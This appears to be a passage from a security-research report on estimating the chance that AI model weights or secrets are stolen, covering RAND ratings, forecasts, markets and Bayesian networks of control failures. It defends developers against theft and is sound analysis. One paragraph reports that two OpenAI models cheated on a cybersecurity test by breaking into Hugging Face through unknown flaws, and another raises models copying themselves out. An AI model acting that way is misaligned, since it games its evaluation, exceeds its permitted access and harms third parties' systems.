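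### Why state theft is a harder subject

The people who know most about state intrusions usually can't discuss them. An intelligence officer might be allowed to give a number but not the reasons for it, which Delphi and IDEA depend on. A government could run its own panel, using classified intrusions as seed questions, and publish only the combined estimate. Outsiders would have to take that estimate on trust. Even a secret panel would need testing. According to Cooke and colleagues, the US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted experts' numerical probabilities in 1976 and dropped them a few years later because they lacked validation.

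Experts without access to secrets mostly know the same few public cases, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* experts have a correlation of *r* with one another, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. Nine experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8, and no panel with that correlation, however large, is worth more than two. Agreement among such experts can make an estimate look much better supported than it is.

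Secrecy also distorts how forecasts are scored. Suppose each developer has a 10% annual chance of losing its weights, and the public hears about one theft in five. About 2% of developers would then appear to lose their weights each year. A forecaster who said 2% would look calibrated and get a better Brier score than one who correctly said 10%. Asking experts to forecast only thefts that will be publicly confirmed fixes the scoring, but it doesn't show how many thefts stay secret.

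### Testing what can be tested

A developer can create its own seed questions by hiring a red team, specialists who attack its systems with permission. Before seeing the results, outside experts could estimate how many days the team took to gain administrator access, how many employees approved a fake login request, or how long the defenders took to notice. These questions are much more closely related to weight theft than general-knowledge questions are, and the developer knows the answers even if it never publishes them.

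Twenty questions about one company's defences would not be 20 independent tests, though, because a single unexpected weakness could affect many of the answers. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions is worth more than about 15 independent ones. Red teams also have to obey the law and work within a budget, so they can't threaten an employee's family or spend years infiltrating a supplier. An expert who predicts red-team results well may therefore still be wrong about an OC5 operation.

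Analysts can spare experts from estimating very small probabilities by asking narrower questions. To estimate the chance that an operation steals the weights, an analyst could ask how likely it is to get into the network, how likely it is to reach the weights from there, and how likely it is to then copy them out unnoticed. If each answer assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, answers of 20%, 25% and 20% imply a 1% chance of success.

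Small errors in the estimates for each step still multiply. If each step's true probability is 1.44 times its estimate, the overall chance is 3% rather than 1%. Distinguishing 20% from 29% for one step takes about 140 trials, compared with 260 to distinguish 1% from 3% by the same standard. A red team can repeat a single step many times in a year, but nobody can arrange 260 state operations to test the overall estimate.

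None of this helps much with estimating the number of attempts, where even the choice of average can decide the result. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) found that errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to have very fat tails, so the mean may not converge as more experts are added. If eight experts expect one attempt a year and a ninth expects 100, the mean is 12 and the median is 1. The median ignores the ninth expert, even though that expert may be the only one to have read the classified reports.

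## Published estimates of the chance that weights or secrets are stolen

Published figures on the theft of AI models range from 1% to more than 80%, mainly because they measure different things. Some describe one step of one attack, and others describe the chance that a company will admit to a theft by a certain date.

### RAND's scores for attacks on weights

The most detailed ratings come from RAND's 2024 study of weight security. RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 from frontier AI companies, six from government national security agencies, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. They rated 38 methods of attack for each operational capacity. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the draft scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND describes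 the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than averages. RAND also overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker when there was evidence that such attackers had already carried it out.

RAND gave each score from 1 to 5 a probability band, which makes the scores testable. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%.

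| Method of attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reading signals that leak from hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
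| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Of the 38 methods, nine score a 5 for OC4 and 20 score a 5 for OC5. A method counts as successful if it achieves a single step towards the weights of an SL1 company, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the weights are likely to be stolen.

Multiplying the scores along a plausible route doesn't give the probability of theft. For example, a state service might trick an employee into revealing a password, use it to gain wider access and then find a poorly guarded copy of the weights. OC4 scores a 5 for all three steps, so the product would be between 51% and 100%. But RAND's experts had already allowed for the attacker's ability to carry out any earlier attacks that a method depends on, so multiplying counts those steps twice. RAND also says that each score describes whichever attacker in the class is best at that method. OC3 includes both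 crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, so a chain of OC3 scores might describe an attacker with both a syndicate's tools and an employee's access, who may not exist. (A note under the scores refers instead to an "arbitrary" attacker in the class, who would usually be weaker.) And a frontier developer should have better defences than an SL1 company.

Treating the methods as independent alternatives gives an equally useless result. If nine methods each had an 80% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is more than 99.9999%. One success would bring the attacker closer to the weights but might not be nearly enough to copy them.

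RAND used the scores to decide which defences belong at which security level. It counted a method as feasible for a class of attacker if the score was above 1, and generally put the countermeasures in the lowest security level at which the method was feasible. This cut-off is lenient for an asset that a state might try to steal several times a year, because a method with a 15% chance of success would count as infeasible.

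The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about ordinary hacking than about physical break-ins, supply chains and human spies. They probably disagreed because they had seen different evidence. Any security specialist can study how criminals break into companies, but few people have seen how an intelligence service works at its best. RAND found that even some senior security experts had not heard of certain state tools or assumed they were infeasible. The views of the few people with direct experience may be more informative than an average of all the experts' opinions, but readers cannot tell from RAND's scores who gave which opinion.

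### RAND's ratings for secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts for their study of algorithmic secrets, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The study lists 44 methods of attack. Six are new, including overhearing or watching staff at work, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and learning secrets from former employees.

The ratings can't be read in the same way as those for weights, although they look similar. Participants said whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers combined the yes-or-no answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score therefore seems to mean that many experts thought an attack feasible, not that it was likely to succeed. If all 20 experts thought an attack had a 30% chance of success and considered that feasible, the attack would get the top score.

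The participants worried more about human sources than about any other kind of threat. They rated these threats, and other weaknesses in how a company manages its people, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. But in the ratings for weights, bribery scored only a 1 for OC1 and OC2. The difference makes sense because an amateur with $1,000 is unlikely to persuade someone to copy terabytes of weights but might learn a valuable training method by chatting to a researcher at a conference. In many of the leaks that worried the participants, an employee simply says too much, without being bribed or threatened.

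Only three of the 20 participants had expertise in human intelligence, so the finding doesn't simply reflect the views of specialists in that field. Background did affect opinions on soundproofing and shielding against leaked signals. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered such measures essential against states.

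### The AI 2027 security forecast

The security forecast for AI 2027 comes closer to giving probabilities. Dean's standard for weights is a 95% chance of defeating an attempt in under two months. The corresponding standard for secrets is a 95% chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most valuable kilobytes of information from the past month.

The two-month limit makes the standard for weights easier to meet than it sounds, because RAND defines an OC4 operation as lasting a year and an OC5 operation as lasting several years. A developer could meet Dean's standard for level 4 even if most OC4 operations succeeded in their third month.

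Dean also reports two polls. In November 2024, 27 of the 30 participants at an AI security workshop in Berkeley responded to three statements:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will "most likely" steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help | 17 | 5 | 5 |
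| With a budget of over $100 billion, the government could secure a whole frontier project to SL5 within six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The first result means that 78% of respondents thought a theft more likely than not, though it is easy to misreport as a 78% chance of theft. Respondents who put the chance at 55% and those who put it at 95% would presumably both have agreed. People who attend AI security workshops are also probably more worried about theft than security specialists in general.

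The second poll, of ten people in January 2025, did collect probabilities. On average, participants gave a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had chosen the researchers to avoid this. They gave 32% for a similar Chinese project. They also gave a 47% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027.

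To estimate leaks of secrets, Dean assumes that in December 2024, five of the 1,000 employees with access to the leading American developer's most valuable information (0.5%) were passing it to China, either as spies or under coercion. This is roughly the rate of spies that Dean gives for the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. The assumed rate peaks at 1% in 2026, or 20 of 2,000 employees.

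Under these assumptions, if each of 1,000 employees independently has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is over 99%. Dean never states a probability that secrets are stolen, but the assumed rate makes it nearly certain that someone at the leading developer is already leaking information. The January poll's 51% chance of at least one spy among 200 people implies a somewhat lower rate of about 0.36% per person, while Dean's 0.5% would give a 63% chance. One wartime weapons project is weak evidence for either rate, though, because its enemies, screening and type of secret were different from those of an AI developer.

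### How the forecast compares with events so far

In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, so the lack of a publicly confirmed theft by December 2026 isn't evidence for or against that prediction.

Dean's predictions about security levels are already due. The forecast had the leading American developer at level 2 for weights in December 2025 and level 3 in December 2026, with its secrets at level 2 on both dates. The first prediction looks about right. Participants in a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) thought that security at many AI labs was closer to that of universities or start-ups. The prediction for December 2026 is harder to check, since level 3 means a 95% chance of stopping crime syndicates and insiders, and no public record shows how many have tried. The contractors who gained access to an Anthropic model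 in 2026 used it through an API key and did not get its weights, so that incident is little evidence of whether the company met the standard.

Dean also expected China to start merging its AI companies into a national project around mid-2026 and to protect its leading model's weights at level 3 by December. This looks wrong, at least for released models, because the best model whose weights anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese and came out in November 2026. Dean expected China to remain about six months behind until it stole the American weights, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The real gap could be wider, since closed developers may have stronger unreleased models.

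But AI's hacking ability has probably grown faster than Dean expected. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face on their own while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, using at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Dean had forecast that in December 2026 a model could complete half of the hacking tasks that take a top five-person team five hours. Finding and combining three unknown flaws would probably take such a team longer than that.

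### Markets and forecasting platforms

The Hugging Face incident led to an unusually specific forecast, Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"...* (2026), on whether the models also copied any of OpenAI's weights out of the company. In September 2026, the forecast was 7%, based on 14 forecasters. The question is a poor guide to espionage because the thief would be an AI model, not a state. Dean had put the chance that the leading American developer's best model could copy itself out at below 1% for December 2026, but the Metaculus forecasters already knew that OpenAI's models had broken into another company.

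In May 2022, Metaculus asked whether the weights of Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, OPT-175B, would become public through a leak or hack by the start of 2023 (*Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available...*, 2022). The median forecast from 57 forecasters was 1%, and the mean was 3.4%. No leak occurred before the deadline. About two months later, the weights of another Meta model, LLaMA, appeared online. The forecasters weren't wrong about OPT-175B, but anyone who had used their 1% as a general estimate for leaks at Meta would not have expected the LLaMA leak.

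Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, a set of questions run with journalists at Vox, includes a broader one on whether anyone will steal or leak the weights of any frontier developer's model before 2030. Only six forecasters answered it. Because leaks count, an employee posting a model online would resolve the question just as theft by a state intelligence agency would.

The highest near-term figure comes from Manifold, a site where people bet play money. In its market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models...*, traders bet on whether Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose before 2027 that it had suffered a cyberattack and believed its weights had been stolen. The price in May 2026 implied a 41% chance. A single bet of 78 units of play money had just moved it from 43% to 40%, so it hardly reflects a settled view among traders.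 The account that placed the bet, marked as a bot, put the chance at 18%, and another bot had estimated about 25%.

The market's price was also hard to reconcile with the record of known thefts. A 41% chance over the remaining seven months, spread across four developers, implies about 0.23 announced thefts per developer per year. The earlier calculation from 20 firm-years without a known theft gave a 95% upper bound of 0.15. Traders could have believed that the risk was rising fast, but the bot's 18% is much easier to defend because it implies a rate of about 0.085, which is below that bound. By early December, none of the four companies had announced a theft.

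A second market, Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights...*, implies a 50% chance before 2030. Hardly anyone has traded on it, so this figure may reflect the market's starting probability more than traders' beliefs about Russia.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which would be a good place to ask about weight theft. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives highlights of the survey from May and June 2026, and they do not include such a question. The closest question is about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which the median expert expected to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Neither total would include a state secretly copying a model. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters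 Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes an earlier survey, which focused on AI research, company valuations, hiring and infrastructure. The panel has also had a round on security and geopolitics, where a question about theft would fit better.

### Theft and public confirmation

Most of these platforms' questions depend on someone confirming a theft, because the organisers need a way to settle them. Leaving aside false reports, for a single possible theft

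P(confirmed by the deadline) = P(theft) × P(confirmed by the deadline, given theft).

If the Metaculus forecasters thought that a real copying of OpenAI's weights had a 50% chance of being confirmed before 2027, their 7% would imply a 14% chance that it happened. If they thought confirmation was 90% likely, it would imply about 8%. The 90% figure seems more reasonable here, since OpenAI knew about the incident and had good reason to search its logs. Confirmation would be less likely after a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service, because the company might not know there was anything to investigate.

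The Russian market resolves "yes" only if someone steals the weights and a government, the victim, a major security company or a news investigation then publicly blames a Russian actor. Some cases also require corroboration, and blaming unnamed "state-sponsored actors" is not enough. A denial by the victim counts heavily against a "yes". Russia could therefore steal a frontier model in 2027 and run it for years, and the market could still resolve "no".

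Deadlines lower the probability further. The intruders at SolarWinds went undetected for about 15 months, so a theft may become public only after a question has closed. A question's wording can also make its forecast respond to changes unrelated to security. For example, a law requiring developers to announce thefts within a week should raise the probability on the first Manifold market, even if theft becomes no more likely.

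### Comparing the estimates

| Source | Asset | Attacker | Period | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Weights, at an SL1 company | OC4 and OC5 | One operation | Over 80% for 9 of 38 methods (OC4) and 20 of 38 (OC5); partial success counts | Interviews with 32 experts, plus workshops |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Secrets | OC1 to OC5 | None given | Human sources highly feasible for every class | Yes-or-no ratings, 20 participants |
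| Dean, level 3 forecast | Weights | OC3 | Under two months, in December 2026 | At most 5% per attempt | Author's judgement |
| Dean, first poll | Weights of any US company | Any state | Before 2030 | 21 of 27 say theft is "most likely" | Workshop poll |
| Dean, staff assumption | Secrets | China | At any one time, 2024–2026 | 0.5–1% of privileged staff compromised | Comparison with the Manhattan Project |
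| Manifold, four developers | Weights | Any cyberattacker | Before 2027 | 41% in May 2026; requires disclosure | Play-money market |
| Manifold, Russia | Weights | Russian actors | Before 2030 | 50%; requires public attribution | Play-money market with very few trades |
| Metaculus, Hugging Face | OpenAI's weights | OpenAI's own models | Confirmed before 2027 | 7% in September 2026 | 14 forecasters |
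| Metaculus, OPT-175B | One model's weights | Anyone, including leakers | May 2022 to January 2023 | 1% | 57 forecasters |

The November 2024 poll agrees reasonably well with the base rates once both are expressed as thefts per developer per year. The poll covers just over five years, to the end of 2029. If there are five American frontier developers, a 50% chance of at least one theft in that time requires only about 0.027 thefts per developer per year, and a 90% chance requires 0.09. The earlier estimates, based on the record of no known thefts, were 0.025 if every theft becomes public and 0.125 if one in five does. The poll's "most likely" therefore implies a much lower annual risk per developer than the phrase might suggest.

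The 41% market price is hard to reconcile with the poll. If only one theft in five becomes public, that price would imply more than one theft per developer per year, and almost everyone in the poll should then have considered a theft before 2030 nearly certain. The thin trading is a good reason to give the price little weight.

Converting RAND's scores to the same units would require knowing how many operations states launch, how the steps of an attack depend on one another, and how much better a frontier developer's defences are than an ordinary company's. The figures for secrets are even harder to compare, because Dean's assumption about staff makes some leaking almost certain but doesn't show whether the leaks add up to a material part of any secret. No row of the table gives the figure a security team would most want, which is the annual probability that an OC4 or OC5 operation steals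 the weights of a developer with known defences.

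## Attack chains, Bayesian networks and controls that fail together

The earlier example multiplied a 20% chance of getting into the network, a 25% chance of reaching the weights and a 20% chance of copying them out, which gave a 1% chance of theft. Such a calculation gives the wrong answer if it ignores how the steps depend on one another, or if the attackers can take another route or try again.

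### Multiplying the steps

The rule for a chain of three steps is

P(theft) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2).

People often multiply the overall success rates of the steps, ignoring how success at one step changes the chance of success at the next. This is correct only if the steps are independent. Suppose half of all operations come from a skilled service that succeeds at each step 50% of the time, and half come from a weaker one that succeeds 10% of the time. The overall success rate of each step is 30%, which gives 2.7% for three steps. The true figure is the average of 12.5% and 0.1%, or 6.3%. Most operations that succeed at the first step are the skilled service's, so the success rate among the remaining operations rises to 43% at the second step and 48% at the third.

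In their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the probability of each step, assuming the previous one had succeeded. This works only if the experts also assume that the attacker has completed all the earlier steps. In the example, an expert who considered only the second step would put the probability of the third at 43%.

Averaging several experts' answers step by step can cause the same error. Suppose one expert gives each step of a three-step attack a 50% chance of success and another gives each step 10%. Averaging their answers at each step gives the whole attack a 2.7% chance, while averaging their final results gives 6.3%. Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking all the inputs for each simulation run from a single expert.

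A chain also describes only one route. If several independent routes have success probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

Adding an insider route with a 1% chance and a supplier route with a 2% chance to the original 1% chain raises the total to about 4%. But routes often share a step. Suppose an attacker has two ways into a network, each of which works 90% of the time, and then faces a final barrier that fails 10% of the time. The attacker gets into the network 99% of the time, so the chance of theft is 9.9%. Treating the two ways in as independent 9% routes would give 17%, because it counts the shared barrier as two separate barriers.

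Repeated tries can matter even more. If the attackers in the original chain get three independent tries at each step and nobody notices their failures, the chance of theft rises from 1% to 14%.

Modellers can allow for routes that nobody thought of by adding a "leak" term, the probability that the event happens in some way the model leaves out. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges the importance of this term but sets it to zero for simplicity. That is hard to defend for a well-protected developer. If its defences cut the combined probability of theft through the listed routes to 0.1%, and the unlisted routes have a 1% chance, the model leaves out most of the risk.

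### Controls that share a weakness

Dependence between control failures matters most when a developer relies on several layers of defence. Suppose a thief has to get past three controls that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail 0.1% of the time.

Engineers call the failure of several controls through a shared weakness a common-cause failure. The simplest way to include it is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group (PTC's *Beta Factor Model* gives a short definition). If each of three controls fails with probability *q*, the chance that all three fail is approximately

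β × q + ((1 − β) × q)³.

With *q* and β both at 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%. A common cause behind only a tenth of the failures has made the combined failure roughly ten times as likely. Adding more layers hardly helps:

| Layers, each failing 10% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a common-cause share of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
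| 8 | 0.000001% | 1.0% |

RAND's benchmark for SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security, and nearly all of their value depends on their independence. If one stolen login opened most of the layers, a developer with eight could have little more protection than two would give.

The 10% share is a round number. The beta-factor model comes from nuclear engineering, and Punnekkat and co-authors attribute its wide use elsewhere to IEC 61508, a safety standard that covers all industries. Nuclear analysts now mostly use finer models, such as the alpha-factor model, which uses past failures to estimate the share that disabled exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.1% of motor-driven pump failures disabled two pumps at once, compared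 with 3.5% of failures caused by the pumps' surroundings, such as heat or debris.

No comparable records exist for the controls around model weights, and the pump figures are a poor substitute because no attacker is searching for what the pumps have in common. Ma and colleagues also found that the shares differ drastically between types of component, so there is little reason to expect pumps and login checks to have the same β.

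Even the nuclear industry has less and less data on common-cause failures. American reactors had 164 recorded common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that estimates will become harder to make and may need a new method.

### What an AI developer's controls have in common

The most obvious shared cause of failure is the identity provider, the service that checks who is logging in. File permissions, network barriers and monitoring tools may all rely on it, so an attacker who controls it can pass as an authorised employee with all of them at once. Attackers used Microsoft's stolen login key in much the same way.

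An administrator who can change permissions, switch off logging and edit alarm rules can also defeat three controls with one account. Staff whose jobs let them pass several controls pose the same problem. A rule that two people must approve each transfer of weights adds little if one of them routinely approves whatever the other asks for.

Suppliers can also be a common cause of failure. One cloud company may run a developer's servers, hold its encryption keys and store its logs. A flaw in one type of chip may affect every machine that holds the weights. SolarWinds' compromised software updates were a common cause of failure for its customers.

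A single factor such as β hides these differences. In digital control systems for reactors, identical software in several backup systems may fail in all of them at once, and Ma and colleagues say a common-cause factor can represent this. But they want analysts to model dependencies explicitly when many other systems depend on one digital system. An identity provider creates dependencies of this kind, and a Bayesian network is one way to model them.

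### How a Bayesian network works

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and their dependencies. Each variable is a node with a set of possible states, such as "yes" and "no". An arrow from one node to another means the state of the first, called the parent, affects the probabilities of the second node's states. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has a single set of probabilities.

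When the analyst learns the state of one node, they can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the others. They can reason along the arrows, from causes to effects, or against them, from effects to likely causes.

Here is a small invented network for one state operation against a developer's weights. The attackers succeed only if all three controls fail.

| Node | Depends on | Probability of "yes" |
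|---|---|---|
| Attackers control the identity system | Nothing | 5% |
| Access check on the weight files fails | Identity system | 80% if they control it, 6% if not |
| Barrier around the weight servers fails | Identity system | 80% if they control it, 6% if not |
| Alarm on outgoing transfers fails | Identity system | 80% if they control it, 6% if not |
| Red team finds an administrator account nobody can explain | Identity system | 60% if they control it, 10% if not |
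| Attackers steal the weights | The three controls | 100% if all three fail, otherwise 0% |

Each control fails 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 9.7% of the time, almost the same as in the earlier example. If the failures were independent, all three would fail 0.09% of the time. The network gives a different answer:

- If the attackers control the identity system, all three controls fail with probability 0.8³ = 51%. This contributes 0.05 × 0.512 = 2.56%.
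- If they do not, all three fail with probability 0.06³ = 0.02%, which contributes another 0.02%.

The total probability is 2.6%, about 28 times the figure that assumes independence. In FAIR, this probability is called the susceptibility. At two such operations a year, the expected number of thefts would be about 0.05. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that combined FAIR with a Bayesian network.

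Now suppose the red team finds an administrator account that nobody can explain. It could belong to the attackers, or an employee might have created it years ago and forgotten it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the attackers control the identity system becomes

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%.

The new figure then changes the probability of theft, as other evidence would:

| What the developer learns | Attackers control the identity system | Attackers steal the weights |
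|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 2.6% |
| The red team finds an unexplained account | 24% | 12% |
| The red team looks and finds none | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| The access check has failed | 41% | 27% |
| The identity system is certainly clean | 0% | 0.02% |

The fourth row shows how treating controls as independent can understate the risk. If the controls were independent, the failure of the access check would leave the other two as reliable as before, and the chance of theft would be about 1%. In the network it is 27%, because the failure is also evidence that the attackers control the identity system, on which the other controls depend. Given that a theft has occurred, the network gives a 99% probability that the attackers controlled the identity system.

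Murray and colleagues call their model a Bayesian network, and it estimates the overall chance that an attack succeeds. But they acknowledge that it has too few links to calculate the chance of success at one step given success at any other, so a developer could not use it to work out what a red team's success at one step implies about the other steps.

### A network for AI cyber risk thresholds

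In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a study of when an AI model makes cyberattacks intolerably more dangerous. AI developers have set their own thresholds for this, but most are yes-or-no cut-offs that depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". Jackson and colleagues propose replacing these cut-offs with probabilities from a Bayesian network.

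Their sample threshold concerns AI that changes attackers' methods dramatically or faster than defenders can cope. They divide it into six areas, including reconnaissance, credential theft and the discovery of software flaws, and then work through phishing, which is one part of one area. The nodes for phishing include how well an AI model writes and how well email filters work, and they lead to a final node for whether an employee opens a malicious email.

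Jackson and colleagues review research that could supply figures for the tables. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing emails that AI had researched and written automatically. The rate was about the same for emails written by human experts, and 12% for ordinary phishing emails. The same research found that an AI model could detect 97% of phishing emails without any false alarms. The chance that an AI-written email gets past such a filter and is then clicked may be higher than the 1.6% given by multiplying 3% by 54%, because the emails that get past the filter may also be the ones most likely to fool people.

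The phishing network is an illustration, and Jackson and colleagues don't use it to estimate the current risk. They describe several limits:

- Nodes that allow only success or failure leave out partial successes.
- Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and security companies may exaggerate threats that help them sell products.
- Someone has to keep revising the diagram as well as its numbers, or it will go out of date.
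- There is no standard way to turn the results of an AI model's tests into probabilities.

The last limit is the most serious when connecting such a network to real test results. A developer can measure how many hacking exercises a model solves, but people still have to judge what to infer from that score about attacks on companies.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that Bayesian networks suit scarce data better than Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs historical datasets. This contrast seems overstated, because Murray and colleagues run their network by Monte Carlo simulation and use experts' ranges where data are missing. A Bayesian network organises judgements and keeps them consistent, but it needs numerical inputs just as a simulation does.

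### Which numbers a developer can measure

A developer can fill in part of a weight-theft network using data from its own systems. Its engineers can trace which controls rely on the identity provider, count the accounts with administrator rights and test how often employees approve a fake login request. They can also calculate how long a large transfer would take. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) calculates this time from the file size and the permitted upload rate, but assumes a value for the daily chance that the defender notices.

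The assumed detection rate can matter more than the measured transfer time. Moving 2 terabytes under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day takes 200 days. If the defender has a 1% chance of noticing each day, the transfer goes unnoticed 13% of the time. At 2% a day, it goes unnoticed less than 2% of the time. The developer knows the transfer time almost exactly but may have little idea which detection rate is right.

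Other nodes rest almost entirely on judgement, including whether a state already controls the identity system, whether it has recruited an employee, and how well each control would hold up against an OC5 operation. A red team that defeats a control shows that it can fail, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the control would stop a state, which may have better tools and more time.

The same table can combine expert judgement with test results. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of imaginary cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. If the 80% failure rate in the example counts as eight failures in ten cases, and the control then fails in one of five real tests, the new estimate is 9 / 15 = 60%. Choosing ten imaginary cases is also a judgement, and choosing 100 would give an estimate of 77%.

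### More numbers than evidence

A fair objection is that a Bayesian network's probability tables grow much faster than the evidence to fill them. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no parents needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Nobody has enough data on state espionage to fill a table that large, and no expert could carefully estimate that many probabilities.

Murray and colleagues considered modelling attacks with attack trees, which map the many series of steps an attacker might take through a particular network. They chose broader steps instead because asking experts for all the necessary estimates might be impossible, and so many parameters could make the model fit its few data points too closely.

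Drawing fewer arrows is one way to reduce the number of probabilities that have to be estimated. The small network above has six nodes with 64 possible combinations of states, but it needs only nine estimated probabilities because the controls depend on one another only through the identity system.

Analysts can also use a simplified "noisy-OR" table, in which they give each cause its own probability of producing the effect and calculate the combinations from those. If control of the identity system disables the transfer alarm 80% of the time and a tampered software update disables it 50% of the time, both together disable it 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the time. Ten causes then need ten probabilities, plus a "leak" term for the chance that the alarm fails when none of them is present, instead of the 1,024 probabilities in a full table. Noisy-OR assumes that each cause works separately, so it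 cannot represent an alarm that fails only when an attacker has both the login system and the logs.

A third reply is that most of the numbers don't need to be accurate. Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to find which ones most affect the result. In the small network, doubling the chance that the attackers control the identity system, from 5% to 10%, raises the probability of theft from 2.6% to 5.1%. Doubling the rate at which each of the three controls fails when the identity system is sound, from 6% to 12%, raises it only to 2.7%. The developer should spend its testing budget on the identity system.

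These replies work reasonably well for the numbers in a network, but they don't help analysts find a missing node. An analyst who left out the identity system would treat the three controls as independent, each with a failure rate of 9.7%. Varying all three rates between 5% and 15% would give a probability of theft of at most 0.34%, so the sensitivity analysis would make the wrong answer look robust. Having engineers look for missing dependencies is therefore more useful than refining the tables.

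### Developers that share suppliers

Thefts from different developers can also have a common cause. Several developers may use the same cloud company, chip maker, login service or data-labelling contractor, so one successful attack on that supplier could expose the weights of all of them.

Suppose five developers each have a 10% annual chance of having their weights stolen. In one case, their risks are independent. In the other, an attack on a shared supplier has a 2% annual chance of exposing all five, and each developer's separate risk is lower, so its total is still 10%.

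| | Independent | Shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of developers that lose weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one loses weights | 41% | 36% |
| All five lose weights | 0.001% | 2% |

When five developers share a supplier, the chance that at least one of them loses its weights is slightly lower, because they are more likely to lose them together. But the chance that all five lose their weights is about 2,000 times as high. This greatly changes the risk for a government worried about the whole industry, even though an individual developer's own risk might not change.

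The size of such a link is even harder to estimate than β within a single company. Nuclear analysts have a milder version of this problem because their data on common-cause failures cover one reactor at a time. Ma and colleagues report concern that applying the same figures across neighbouring reactors would overstate the risk, since the connections between reactors are probably weaker. American researchers plan to recount past failures by site, but there are not yet any comparable failures to count for AI developers.

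Shared causes also weaken the evidence from years without a known theft. Five developers observed for four years provide 20 firm-years of evidence about their separate risks, but only four years of evidence about a supplier they all use. By the rule of three, four years without a known successful attack on that supplier rule out only rates above 0.75 a year, even if every successful attack becomes public. The past rate may also be a poor guide to the future, because a state that notices that five developers rely on one supplier has a good reason to attack the supplier first.

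## Attackers who choose their targets and adapt

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that attempts arrive at a steady rate, as engineers assume for pump failures. But an intelligence service studies its target and picks the method that seems most likely to work. A control that blocks one method may therefore reduce the probability of theft by much less than calculated.

Suppose an attacker has two routes to a developer's weights. Stealing an administrator's login works 8% of the time, and going through a supplier works 6% of the time. The developer then improves its login security, which cuts the success rate of the first route to 1%.

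| How the attacker chooses | Chance of theft before | Chance of theft after |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a route at random | 7% | 3.5% |
| Knows both success rates and takes the better route | 8% | 6% |
| Takes the login route, unaware of the improvement | 8% | 1% |
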